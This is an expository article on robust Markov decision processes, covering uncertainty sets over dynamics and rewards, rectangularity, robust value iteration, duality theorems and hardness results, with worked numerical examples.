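# Robust Markov decision processes: uncertain dynamics, uncertain rewards, and why the solution is usually one policy

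## Markov decision processes and the two things that can be uncertain

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions, where each decision brings an immediate payoff and affects what can happen next. The model dates from the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used it for problems such as managing a warehouse's stock. To solve an ordinary MDP, a planner must know exactly how the world responds to each action and how much each outcome is worth. A robust MDP relaxes the first requirement. The planner specifies a set of models that might be true and looks for the course of action with the best worst-case result across them. In another version, the planner knows how the world responds and only the payoffs are uncertain.

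In *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) remarked that solutions to robust MDPs are "typically composed of a single policy", meaning one rule for choosing actions. Their own method, designed for uncertain payoffs, builds a set of policies and combines them. This contrast raises two questions. Why does worst-case planning usually produce one policy, when a planner who expects new payoffs can usefully store several? And would stored policies also help if the way the world responds to actions changed, rather than the payoffs?

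### States, actions and policies

An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. For each state $s$ and action $a$ there is a reward $r(s,a)$, and for each possible next state $s'$ there is a probability $P(s,a,s')$ of landing there. The whole collection $P$ is the dynamics of the process, or its transition kernel. A starting distribution $p_0$ over states and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, complete the model. "Markov" means that the current state and action fix the odds of the next state, whatever happened earlier. (Rewards can depend on the next state as well. With known dynamics one can average that dependence away, but Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, warns that the shortcut is not generally available in robust problems.)

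An example is a machine that is either working or broken. When it is working, the operator can run it slowly, for a reward of 1 and no risk of breaking it, or fast, for a reward of 2 and a one-half chance that it is broken at the next step. When it is broken, the only action is to repair it, which has a reward of −2 and always succeeds. The machine starts working, and $\gamma = 1/2$, which is far lower than in most applications but keeps the arithmetic short.

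A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind, a history-dependent policy, can use every state visited and every action taken so far, and it can choose at random. An example is "run fast until the first breakdown, then slowly from then on". A stationary policy depends only on the current state. It can still be random, as when the operator tosses a coin each time the machine is working, or deterministic, as in "always run fast". Grand-Clément points out that history-dependent policies can be difficult to store and deploy, and that a random choice among medical treatments would be hard to explain to the people who have to carry it out.

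### Return, value and the Bellman equation

The return of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns:

$$R(\pi; P, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \big].$$

A reward one step away is multiplied by $\gamma$, a reward two steps away by $\gamma^2$, and so on. The value function $v^\pi(s)$ is the return when the process starts in state $s$. Averaging the value function over the starting distribution gives the return.

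For known dynamics and rewards, the best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v(s') \Big] \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

In words, the value of a state is the best available sum of reward now and discounted value later. For the machine, the two equations are

$$v(\text{working}) = \max\{\,1 + \tfrac12 v(\text{working}),\;\; 2 + \tfrac14 v(\text{working}) + \tfrac14 v(\text{broken})\,\},$$

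$$v(\text{broken}) = -2 + \tfrac12 v(\text{working}).$$

The equations have exactly one solution, 2.4 for working and −0.8 for broken, and running fast attains the maximum. The solution can be found by starting from any guess and repeatedly replacing it with the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, which is why there cannot be two solutions. Starting from zero, the estimates for the working state are 2, 2, 2.25, 2.31 and so on, approaching 2.4.

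Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so in an ordinary MDP a policy that uses the history can do no better. Suppose that a history-dependent policy acts for one step from state $s$, and that the process then stops and gives the optimal value of the next state as a final reward. Whatever the history, the policy can get at most $v(s)$, the maximum in the Bellman equation. The same bound holds over any number of steps, and discounting shrinks the final reward to zero as that number grows. This argument uses one fixed $P$ throughout, so it does not automatically carry over to a planner who is unsure of $P$.

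### Occupancy measures

There is a second way to write the return, and it matters more than the Bellman equation for much of what follows. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \Pr(s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a) + \gamma \Pr(s_1 = s,\, a_1 = a) + \gamma^2 \Pr(s_2 = s,\, a_2 = a) + \cdots$$

Grand-Clément uses the term state-action frequencies for the same quantity. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies it by $1-\gamma$, so that the entries add up to 1. Without that factor they add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 for the machine. The return is then occupancy times reward, added up over all pairs:

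$$R(\pi; P, r) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

For three policies of the machine the sums come out as follows.

| Policy | Working, slow (reward 1) | Working, fast (reward 2) | Broken, repair (reward −2) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always fast | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Fast until the first breakdown, then slow | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |

If the reward for a repair falls from −2 to −4, the occupancies stay the same, so there is no need to simulate the machine again. The return of "always fast" becomes 1.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is now worse than running slowly. This separation of dynamics from reward is the basis of the account in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) of how a learning system can take on new tasks without further training.

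Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The discounted time spent in a state has to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it:

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s,a,s')\, \mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

These constraints are linear, so when the dynamics are fixed, the occupancy measures of all policies, including history-dependent ones, form a polytope. This is a flat-sided convex shape whose corners correspond to deterministic stationary policies. For the machine, let $x$ and $y$ be the occupancies of running slowly and running fast. The constraints reduce to $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac58 y = 1$ with $x, y \ge 0$, which describes a line segment with "always slow" at one end and "always fast" at the other.

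The third policy in the table depends on history, but its occupancy measure also lies on the segment. The fast setting accounts for 1.33 of its 1.67 units of working time. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.8, so a stationary policy that runs fast with probability 0.8 whenever the machine works has the same occupancy measure and the same return. The same kind of division turns any point of the polytope, in any MDP, into a stationary policy.

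All of this holds only for a fixed $P$, because the dynamics appear in the flow constraints. If the chance of a breakdown is $q$ instead of one half, the "always fast" end of the segment moves from 1.6 to $4/(2+q)$.

### When the dynamics are wrong

Planners rarely know transition probabilities and have to estimate them, often from few observations. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, describe optimal solutions as very sensitive to these probabilities. In the machine example, running fast is better only if $q$ is below two thirds. An operator who has seen three breakdowns in six fast runs would estimate $q$ at one half, but could hardly rule out two thirds.

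Routing an aircraft around storms is an everyday case. In *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong model each region on the flight path as stormy or clear, with some probability of changing before the next weather report arrives in 15 minutes. The route can then respond as the weather develops, instead of avoiding every region with a forecast storm. But the probabilities come from counts of past weather, and Nilim and colleagues warn that a slight error in them can change the best route considerably. The available information could also be poor. The US convective forecast of the early 2000s typically had a false alarm rate of 0.75, when the aviation authority wanted at most 0.20, and detected storms with a probability of 0.28, when it wanted at least 0.80.

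More data does not always solve the problem, because the data may come from a simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define a dynamics gap as the average difference between the simulator's next-state probabilities and the real ones. In one of their examples, a robot's battery voltage drops under load, so the motors deliver less torque than a simulator without a battery model predicts. More runs of the same simulator would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong dynamics. Aljalbout and colleagues add that a policy trained in simulation may do well there by exploiting the simulator's errors.

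### When the rewards are wrong

A planner can also have the dynamics right and the objective wrong. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, observe that dynamics are often fairly stable within an application, while rewards vary with the user. They explain that users find rewards hard to state partly because they struggle to turn preferences into the exact numbers an MDP needs for every state and action. People also tend to confuse a state's own value with the value of what it leads to. For example, a motorway junction may seem valuable only because of the roads beyond it.

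Driving directions are an example of known dynamics with uncertain rewards. A road map shows which street a right turn leads to, but not how a particular traveller weighs traffic against distance, hills, safety or scenery. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that infers these preferences from recorded trips, on a network with about 200 million states. Even with that much data, the rewards remain uncertain because several reward functions can explain the same trips.

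The same problem arises in robotics. *Physical AI* (2026) lists an objective gap alongside the dynamics gap. In its example, a simulated robot gets credit for inserting a part to the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. A more accurate friction model would not correct this error, so the definition of success has to change.

Sometimes the reward is uncertain only because the task has not been announced yet. Di Ventura and colleagues study this setting using a family of MDPs with the same states, actions and dynamics, in which the system learns the reward only after training. A planner that learns the reward before acting can prepare several policies and choose among them. It cannot do this if the reward is never revealed, as with the traveller whose preferences stay hidden throughout the trip.

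### Uncertainty sets and the worst case

Robust planning replaces the single model with an uncertainty set, the set of all models the planner treats as possible. When the dynamics are uncertain, this is a set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition kernels. A simple way to build it is to start from an estimate $\hat P$ and include every kernel whose entries are all within some margin of the estimated ones, with a narrower margin for transitions the planner has observed often. Nilim and colleagues instead include every matrix of storm probabilities under which the likelihood of the recorded weather is above a threshold, which they set to match a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

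The planner then solves a maximin problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; R(\pi; P, r).$$

The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return, and the outer maximum ranges over all history-dependent policies. The chosen policy is guaranteed to achieve at least its worst-case return if the true dynamics lie in $\mathcal{P}$, but has no such guarantee otherwise.

Suppose the machine's breakdown probability could be anything from one quarter to three quarters. The return of "always fast" then ranges from 3.11 down to 1.82, while "always slow" returns 2 whatever the probability. The maximin choice is to run slowly. If the original estimate of one half was right, running slowly returns 0.4 less than running fast.

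With uncertain rewards, the minimum runs over a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions and $P$ stays fixed. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) calls this problem a reward-robust MDP. If the breakdown probability is known to be one half but a repair might cost anything from 1 to 4, "always fast" returns between 1.6 and 2.8, and the maximin choice is again to run slowly. A planner can also treat both rewards and dynamics as uncertain, using a single set of possible reward-dynamics pairs.

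Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too conservative for uncertain rewards and prefer to minimise regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward. By this measure, "always fast" is better than "always slow" in the repair example, because it falls short by at most 0.4, while "always slow" can fall short by 0.8.

Writers on robust MDPs often describe the inner minimum as the move of an adversary, or "nature", who sees the policy and picks the worst model for it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues that shares its title with Grand-Clément's notes, presents the whole subject as such a game. The adversary represents the worst case, and a planner who adopts the maximin criterion need not believe that anyone is working against them. Describing the problem as a game is useful because one must then specify what the adversary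 may do, for instance whether it can pick the worst probabilities separately in each state, a property called rectangularity.

In the problem as stated, the adversary picks one model before the process starts and cannot change it, whereas a history-dependent policy can respond to events as they happen. An operator who runs the machine fast for a while and counts the breakdowns gathers evidence about $q$, but a stationary policy cannot use that evidence.

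## Planning when the dynamics are uncertain

When the machine's breakdown probability was uncertain, finding the maximin policy only required comparing two numbers. A realistic problem has too many policies to list and infinitely many kernels to check each against. Whether a computer can solve it depends largely on the shape of the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$.

Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, who noticed that these problems resemble stochastic games. Lloyd Shapley had introduced those games, in which two players jointly steer a Markov process, in 1953. The subject became active in the mid-2000s. Nilim and El Ghaoui published a robust version of the Bellman equation in 2005, as did Iyengar in a separate paper the same year. In all three papers, the adversary picks the next-state probabilities separately for every state and action. In 2013, Wiesemann,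 Kuhn and Rustem worked out the theory for a larger class of sets, where the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other.

### Rectangular sets

An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product over state-action pairs,

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{sa},$$

where each $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ is a set of probability distributions over the next state. The adversary can combine any distribution from one of these sets with any distribution from the others. An s-rectangular set is a product over states only, $\mathcal{P} = \prod_s \mathcal{P}_s$, and each element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ lists the next-state distributions for all the actions in $s$ at once. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. The name comes from geometry. In a rectangle, the first coordinate of a point places no limit on the second, whereas in a disc it does.

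Suppose the machine also has a medium speed, and both medium and high speed cause more breakdowns in humid air. If the humidity is constant but unknown, both breakdown probabilities depend on the same value. The set of possible kernels is then not sa-rectangular, because the adversary cannot combine dry air at medium speed with humid air at high speed. It is still s-rectangular, because both speeds are actions in the working state. If humidity also affected the chance that a repair succeeds, it would link the transition probabilities of two states, and the set would be neither sa-rectangular nor s-rectangular.

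A set of kernels is s-rectangular exactly when combining any two of its kernels state by state always produces another kernel in the set. The combined kernel copies the probabilities for some states from the first kernel and for the remaining states from the second.

### From data to an uncertainty set

Consider a planner with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action pays 1 and changes nothing. The risky action pays 2, but with probability $p$ it ends all reward from then on. Always playing safe returns $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Always taking the risk returns

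$$\frac{2}{1 - 0.9(1-p)} = \frac{2}{0.1 + 0.9p},$$

which is 10.53 at $p = 0.1$. A planner who is sure of that figure should take the risk, though only just, because the two policies tie at $p = 1/9$, or about 0.11. If $p$ could be anything from 0.05 to 0.3, the risky policy returns between 13.79 and 5.41, and the robust choice is the safe action.

Such a range usually comes from an estimate $\hat P$ and a distance around it. For an sa-rectangular set, the planner draws one ball around each estimated distribution:

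$$\mathcal{P}_{sa} = \{\, p : d(p, \hat P(s,a)) \le \varepsilon_{sa} \,\}.$$

For an s-rectangular set, one budget $\varepsilon_s$ covers all the actions in a state, so a large error in one action's probabilities leaves less room for errors in the others. The distance can be the largest difference between corresponding entries, the sum of the absolute differences, the Euclidean distance or a statistical measure such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

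Nilim and El Ghaoui prefer the last of these because it connects the size of the set to the data. If $f$ is the vector of observed frequencies, the divergence $\sum_j f(j) \log\big(f(j)/p(j)\big)$ measures how much less likely the observations are under $p$ than under $f$. They argue that giving every entry its own interval describes statistical error poorly and leads to very conservative policies.

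The risky action has one unknown number, so the standard large-sample threshold for 95% confidence is 1.92 divided by the number of trials. A planner who has taken the risk 20 times and seen two endings gets a range for $p$ of about 0.02 to 0.28. With 20 endings in 200 trials, the range narrows to about 0.06 to 0.15. Both ranges contain values above 0.11, so the robust planner still chooses the safe action. If the observed frequency stays at one in ten, the robust planner needs about 3,000 trials before taking the risk. It needs so many because the two actions are nearly tied at $p = 0.1$, where playing safe by mistake loses only 0.53.

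When several distributions are unknown, rectangularity makes the uncertainty set larger than the data require. Nilim and El Ghaoui start from a likelihood region for a whole transition matrix, in which all the rows share one allowance for poor fit. They then project the region onto each row separately, which in effect gives every row the entire allowance. The product of these projections contains matrices with every row at its limit, and the observations would be far less likely under such a matrix than the original region permits.

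Grand-Clément notes that if an uncertainty set built from random data contains the true kernel with probability 95%, the robust policy achieves at least its computed worst-case return with probability 95% or more. This holds whatever the set's shape. The probability can exceed 95% because the policy may also achieve that return under a true kernel outside the set.

### Evaluating a policy is the adversary's own MDP

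Before looking for the best policy, the planner must be able to find the worst-case return of a given one. If the policy $\pi$ is stationary and $\mathcal{P}$ is s-rectangular and compact (for a set of kernels, this means that it includes its boundary), finding the worst kernel is an ordinary MDP in which the adversary makes the decisions. The states are unchanged, and the adversary's actions in state $s$ are the elements of $\mathcal{P}_s$. For each choice, the adversary receives the negative of the planner's expected reward, and the next state is drawn from the chosen probabilities, averaged over the planner's actions.

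A stationary deterministic policy for the adversary picks one element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ in every state. Because $\mathcal{P}$ is a product, every such list of picks is a kernel in $\mathcal{P}$, and every kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ is such a list. The facts about ordinary MDPs therefore carry over. The worst-case values of $\pi$ are the only solution of

$$v(s) = \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a \pi(s,a) \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_s(a,s')\, v(s') \Big] \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

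and a single kernel is the worst one from all starting states at once. Without the product structure this breaks down. A choice in one state would restrict the choices in another, and an MDP has no place for such a restriction.

By the same reasoning, an adversary who faces a stationary policy loses nothing by committing to one kernel. The adversary's problem is then an ordinary MDP, which has a stationary optimal policy, so changing the probabilities between visits doesn't help. Nilim and El Ghaoui considered both versions of the game. A fixed kernel is easier to estimate, but the game against it seemed hard to solve over a finite number of steps, so they solved the game against a changing kernel, which can only be more pessimistic. They show that, with discounting, the gap between the two values shrinks geometrically as the number of steps grows and vanishes over an infinite horizon.

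### Robust value iteration

To find the best policy, the planner adds a maximum to the equation above. The result is the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(s)} \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a \pi(s,a) \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_s(a,s')\, v(s') \Big].$$

Here $\pi(s)$ ranges over all ways of choosing an action in state $s$, including random ones. Robust value iteration solves the equation by repetition:

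1. Start with any guess $v$, such as zero everywhere.
2. In each state, find the adversary's best reply to each possible $\pi(s)$, using the current $v$ as the value of the next state.
3. Choose the $\pi(s)$ with the highest value after that reply, and make this value the new $v(s)$.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the values barely change, then use the last choices of $\pi(s)$ as the policy.

Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as in the ordinary case. With $p$ between 0.05 and 0.3, the adversary's best reply to the risky action is always $p = 0.3$. The risky action is therefore worth $2 + 0.9 \times 0.7v$, and the safe action is worth $1 + 0.9v$.

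| Pass | Safe action | Risky action | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 3.93 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 4.65 | 4.55 | 4.65 |
| 5 | 5.18 | 4.93 | 5.18 |

The risky action is better for the first three passes. The estimate after $k$ passes is the value of a problem that lasts only $k$ steps, and when there is so little future reward to lose, the extra immediate reward outweighs the risk. From the fourth pass on, the safe action is better, and the estimates climb towards 10.

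Under Grand-Clément's stopping rule, iteration ends once no value changes by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ in a pass. The estimates are then within $\varepsilon$ of the solution, and the policy falls short of the best worst-case value by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In the example, the policy is correct from the fourth pass on, but the estimate takes 42 passes to come within 0.1 of the answer. The general bound guarantees this within 53 passes.

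The extra computation in robust planning comes from finding the adversary's reply. When the uncertainty is an interval for a single number, the adversary picks one of the endpoints. For sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Nilim and El Ghaoui reduce the adversary's problem to minimising a convex function of one variable, which a computer can do by repeatedly halving an interval. They calculate that robustness multiplies the total computation by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, which they describe as "practically no extra computing cost". If each set is instead a list of $K$ scenarios, the computation grows by a factor of $K$.

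These figures are for sa-rectangular sets. With s-rectangular sets, the planner must solve a small game in every state on every pass. This takes longer, though several papers from the early 2020s give fast methods for common distances. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, also has a robust version. Each round requires solving the adversary's entire MDP, so it takes much more computation than a pass of value iteration.

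A third method, linear programming, is harder to extend to robust MDPs. An ordinary MDP can be written as a linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, and fast solvers exist for such programs. The robust Bellman equation contains both a maximum and a minimum, and in general it leads to neither a linear nor a convex program. Grand-Clément describes an exact linear program for sa-rectangular sets with flat sides, but it has separate variables for every deterministic policy. With two actions and 100 states, there are about $10^{30}$ such policies. For s-rectangular sets, a 2025 paper by Grand-Clément and Petrik gives a convex program whose solution comes as close as desired to the robust values.

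### The main theorem

Suppose that $\mathcal{P}$ is s-rectangular, compact and convex, where convex means that the average of any two kernels in the set is also in the set. The central theorem in Grand-Clément's notes then has three parts. First, strong duality holds over stationary policies:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi; P, r) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \max_{\pi} R(\pi; P, r).$$

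Second, some stationary policy does as well in the worst case as any other policy, including those that use the history. Third, a single stationary policy is optimal from every starting state and every probability distribution over starting states. A policy is optimal in this sense exactly when it attains the maximum in the robust Bellman equation in every state.

The left side of the equality is what the planner can guarantee by choosing first, and the right side is what the planner gets if the adversary has to choose first. The planner can never do worse by choosing second, so the right side is at least as large. That the two are equal is less obvious, because the classical minimax theorems require a function concave in one player's choice and convex in the other's. The return is generally neither, because the same probabilities apply at every step and their effects multiply.

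The proof avoids this by treating one step at a time. If the value of the next state is held fixed, the expression in the robust Bellman equation is linear in $\pi(s)$ and linear in $P_s$, so a minimax theorem applies within each state. Rectangularity then lets both players combine their choices for each state into a complete policy and a complete kernel.

The second part of the theorem follows from the first. Whatever the planner can guarantee with a history-dependent policy is at most what the planner could get if the adversary announced the kernel first. Once the planner knows the kernel, the problem is an ordinary MDP, where a stationary policy is good enough. By strong duality, a stationary policy can guarantee the same amount without the announcement. (Convexity matters here, because for an s-rectangular set that is not convex, a history-dependent policy can beat all the stationary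 ones.)

It also follows that the robust policy is an ordinary optimal policy for some kernel in the set, which matters for whether several stored policies could do better than one. In the example, an adversary who has to choose first can limit the planner to 10 by announcing any $p$ from 1/9 to 0.3. If the adversary announced 0.05 instead, the planner would switch to the risky action and get 13.79. If the planner has already committed to the safe action, the adversary's choice of $p$ makes no difference.

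### When the best policy is random

With an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can make each action as bad as possible without regard to the others, so each action has a worst-case value that does not depend on how often the planner uses it. The worst-case value of a random choice among the actions is a weighted average of these values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. A deterministic policy that always takes the best action is therefore optimal. This argument needs no minimax theorem, so the results for sa-rectangular sets hold even when the set is not convex.

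With an s-rectangular set, the adversary may make one action better by making another worse. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, a start and a goal, and $\gamma = 1/2$. The goal gives a reward of 1 at every step, forever. The start has two actions. The first reaches the goal at the next step with probability $p$, and the second does so with probability $1-p$ and earns an extra reward of 1 when it succeeds. If an action fails, the process stays at the start and earns no reward. The adversary can choose any $p$ between 0 and 1.

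Let $x$ be the probability that the planner takes the first action. A success is worth 1 with the first action and 2 with the second, counting the discounted value of being at the goal. Since a failure means trying again with everything worth half as much, the value of the start state is

$$v = 2\,\frac{xp + 2(1-x)(1-p)}{1 + xp + (1-x)(1-p)}.$$

For a fixed $x$, this expression either rises or falls steadily with $p$, so the worst $p$ is 0 or 1. At $p = 1$ the value is $2x/(1+x)$, which increases with $x$. At $p = 0$ it is $4(1-x)/(2-x)$, which decreases. The planner does best where the two are equal, and this gives $x^2 + 2x - 2 = 0$, or

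$$x = \sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.73.$$

The guaranteed value is about 0.85. Each deterministic policy guarantees nothing, because the adversary can make its action fail every time. The adversary cannot do this to both actions at once, so the planner does better by mixing them. If the two success probabilities were independent, as in an sa-rectangular set, the adversary could set both to zero and every policy would have a worst-case value of zero.

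Strong duality is easy to check here. If the adversary chooses first, the planner picks the better action and gets the larger of $2p/(1+p)$ and $4(1-p)/(2-p)$. The adversary minimises this by making the two equal, which gives the same quadratic equation. So $p$ is also $\sqrt{3} - 1$, and the value is again 0.85. At this $p$ the planner is indifferent between the two actions, so a random policy can be optimal even in an ordinary MDP.

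The example uses only whole numbers and simple fractions, yet the optimal probability is irrational. By contrast, an ordinary MDP with rational inputs always has an optimal policy with rational entries. The difference matters little in practice because value iteration only approximates the solution. Grand-Clément shows that the planner needs to mix at most the dimension of $\mathcal{P}_s$ plus one actions in each state, so two actions are enough when a single number is uncertain.

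### What fails without rectangularity

If the set is not rectangular, even finding the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no fast general method exists. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and colleagues that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a round trip through $n$ towns joined by one-way roads can visit every town exactly once.

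Each town is a state with a single action, and the reward is 1 whenever a traveller is in the home town, where the journey starts. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road so as to delay each return home as long as possible, but the probabilities of the roads into a town must add up to 1, just as those of the roads out of it do. This condition limits the average time between visits home to $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of towns. The adversary can make every absence last exactly $n$ steps only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. In that case the worst-case return is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and otherwise it is higher. A fast algorithm for computing the worst-case return would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly. The uncertainty set is non-rectangular because the condition on incoming roads ties together probabilities that belong to different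 states.

The second loss is that there may be no single policy that is best from every start. In a simplified version of another of Grand-Clément's examples, the process ends after one decision. In state A the planner receives $1-p$. In state B the planner chooses between receiving nothing and accepting a bet worth $2p-1$. The same unknown $p$, between 0 and 1, applies in both states.

A planner who is sure to start in B should refuse the bet, because it could lose 1. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the planner starts in A or B. The bet pays well exactly when state A pays badly, so it works as insurance. Refusing it guarantees an expected return of only 0, since $p$ could be 1, while accepting it half the time guarantees 1/4 whatever $p$ is. The right decision in B therefore depends on how likely the planner was to start in A, and using a history-dependent policy does not help. The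 Bellman equation cannot express this dependence, because it computes the decision in each state only from the returns possible from that state.

Robust value iteration converges for any compact set, rectangular or not, so its convergence does not rule this out. Because it minimises separately in each state, it solves the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original. In the betting example, it would allow $p$ to be 1 in A and 0 in B, and the resulting policy would refuse the bet. The worst-case value it computes is still a valid guarantee, but it can be lower than what the best policy achieves.

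### The charge of pessimism

The main practical complaint about rectangular sets is that they can be very conservative. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) make this point in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, especially for problems where the transition probabilities in many states depend on a few common causes. For example, if the same unknown humidity affects every machine in a factory, a rectangular set lets the adversary choose the worst humidity for each machine separately, so the policy guards against combinations that cannot occur.

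We can quantify how cautious such a set is. Grand-Clément shows that certain sa-rectangular sets are equivalent to a form of risk aversion in which the planner trusts the estimated model but, at each step, averages over only a worst fraction of the outcomes. In the safe and risky example, suppose the planner is certain that $p = 0.1$ and averages over only the worst third. An event with probability 0.1 makes up 0.3 of that third, so the calculation is the same as for an adversary who can raise $p$ to 0.3, and the risky policy is again worth 5.41. Applying the same criterion once, to the total return instead of each step, would give only 4.23. A rectangular worst case is therefore not always harsher than other cautious criteria, though it does treat errors in different states as unrelated.

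Goyal and Grand-Clement propose sets that relate them. In their model, every next-state distribution is a weighted average of $r$ underlying distributions, or factors:

$$P(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{sa}(i)\, w^i.$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known and the factors $w^i$ are uncertain. If the adversary can choose each factor independently of the others, the set is r-rectangular. One bad factor then affects every state that puts weight on it. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that strong duality holds for these sets, that some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic, and that a version of robust value iteration finds it efficiently. In two numerical examples, their policy had a better worst case than the policy from an s-rectangular set and also did better under the estimated model.

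Grand-Clément's 2026 notes cast doubt on how much the coupling contributes. Because the 2018 model assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return over a factor set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it. Given the value of each next state, the adversary does best when each factor puts as much probability as possible on low-value states, whichever state and action the factor serves. One choice of factors is therefore worst for every state-action pair, and choosing separately for each pair would gain the adversary nothing. A suitable sa-rectangular set would have given the same guarantees, so the improvements in the numerical examples must come from using a different set, perhaps a smaller or better-shaped one.

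If rewards also depend on the next state, the coupling does restrict the adversary, but the problem becomes hard again. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor, and credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. The proof uses the problem of finding the largest clique in a network, which is the largest group of nodes all linked to each other. Each step draws the next node from the same unknown distribution, and the planner earns 1 whenever two successive nodes are not linked (a repeated node counts as not linked). The adversary does best by spreading the probability evenly over the largest clique, which makes the worst-case return one divided by the clique's size. Computing the return therefore gives that size.

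*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) instead lets the adversary move the probabilities away from the estimate at most $k$ times along any path. Suppose the estimate of $p$ for the risky action is 0.1 and each change raises $p$ to 0.3 for one step. Always taking the risk then guarantees 8.63 if one change is allowed, 7.44 if two are, and 5.41 if there is no limit. The safe action is worth 10, so it is still the robust choice, but its advantage is much smaller than with no limit.

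Solving this model takes little more than adding the number of strikes so far to the state. The problem then becomes rectangular again, with $k+1$ copies of each original state. Mannor and colleagues later generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets, in which the probabilities revealed so far can leave at most $k$ different sets of possibilities for the remaining states.

Grand-Clément points out that this approach requires the planner to observe which probabilities the adversary used, while in the standard model the planner sees only which state came next. After a single breakdown, an operator usually cannot tell whether the probabilities had changed or the breakdown was just bad luck. The general version also requires a finite horizon in which no state occurs twice, and for some simple sets $k$ is so large that the added states make the method impractical.

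### How far rectangularity is necessary

Results from 2026 largely rule out any type of uncertainty set that relates errors across states and still keeps the Bellman equation, if the method has to work for every reward function. Grand-Clément presents three equivalences in a set of notes and credits the underlying work to two papers from that year, one by Grand-Clément, Si and Wang and one by Benyamine and colleagues.

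For a compact convex uncertainty set, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct worst-case value for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions if and only if the set is s-rectangular. When there are at least two states and two actions, s-rectangularity is also equivalent to having, for any rewards and discount factor, a policy that is optimal from every starting state. This holds even if policies can use the history. Such a policy can always be deterministic if and only if the set is sa-rectangular.

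The proofs of necessity need only one-step problems. If a set is not a product over states, then for some rewards the worst kernel overall is not the worst in every state. The adversary then has to compromise between states, as in the betting example, and the planner can exploit that compromise in a way that depends on the start.

The condition "for all rewards" matters because it includes rewards that depend on the next state. When rewards do not depend on the next state, the Bellman equation still holds for factor sets and some policy is optimal from every starting state, even though these sets are not rectangular. Grand-Clément describes other sets with the same property, including factor sets whose weights are also uncertain, and sets that treat some states as s-rectangular and the others with factors. But for evaluating policies, each of these sets is equivalent to a rectangular set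 that contains it, and he suggests that working with the rectangular set directly may be easier.

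## Planning when only the rewards are uncertain

Most of the restrictions on uncertainty sets disappear if the planner knows the dynamics and is unsure only of the rewards. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{R}$ then contains reward functions, and the reward-robust MDP is the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; R(\pi; P, r) \;=\; \max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

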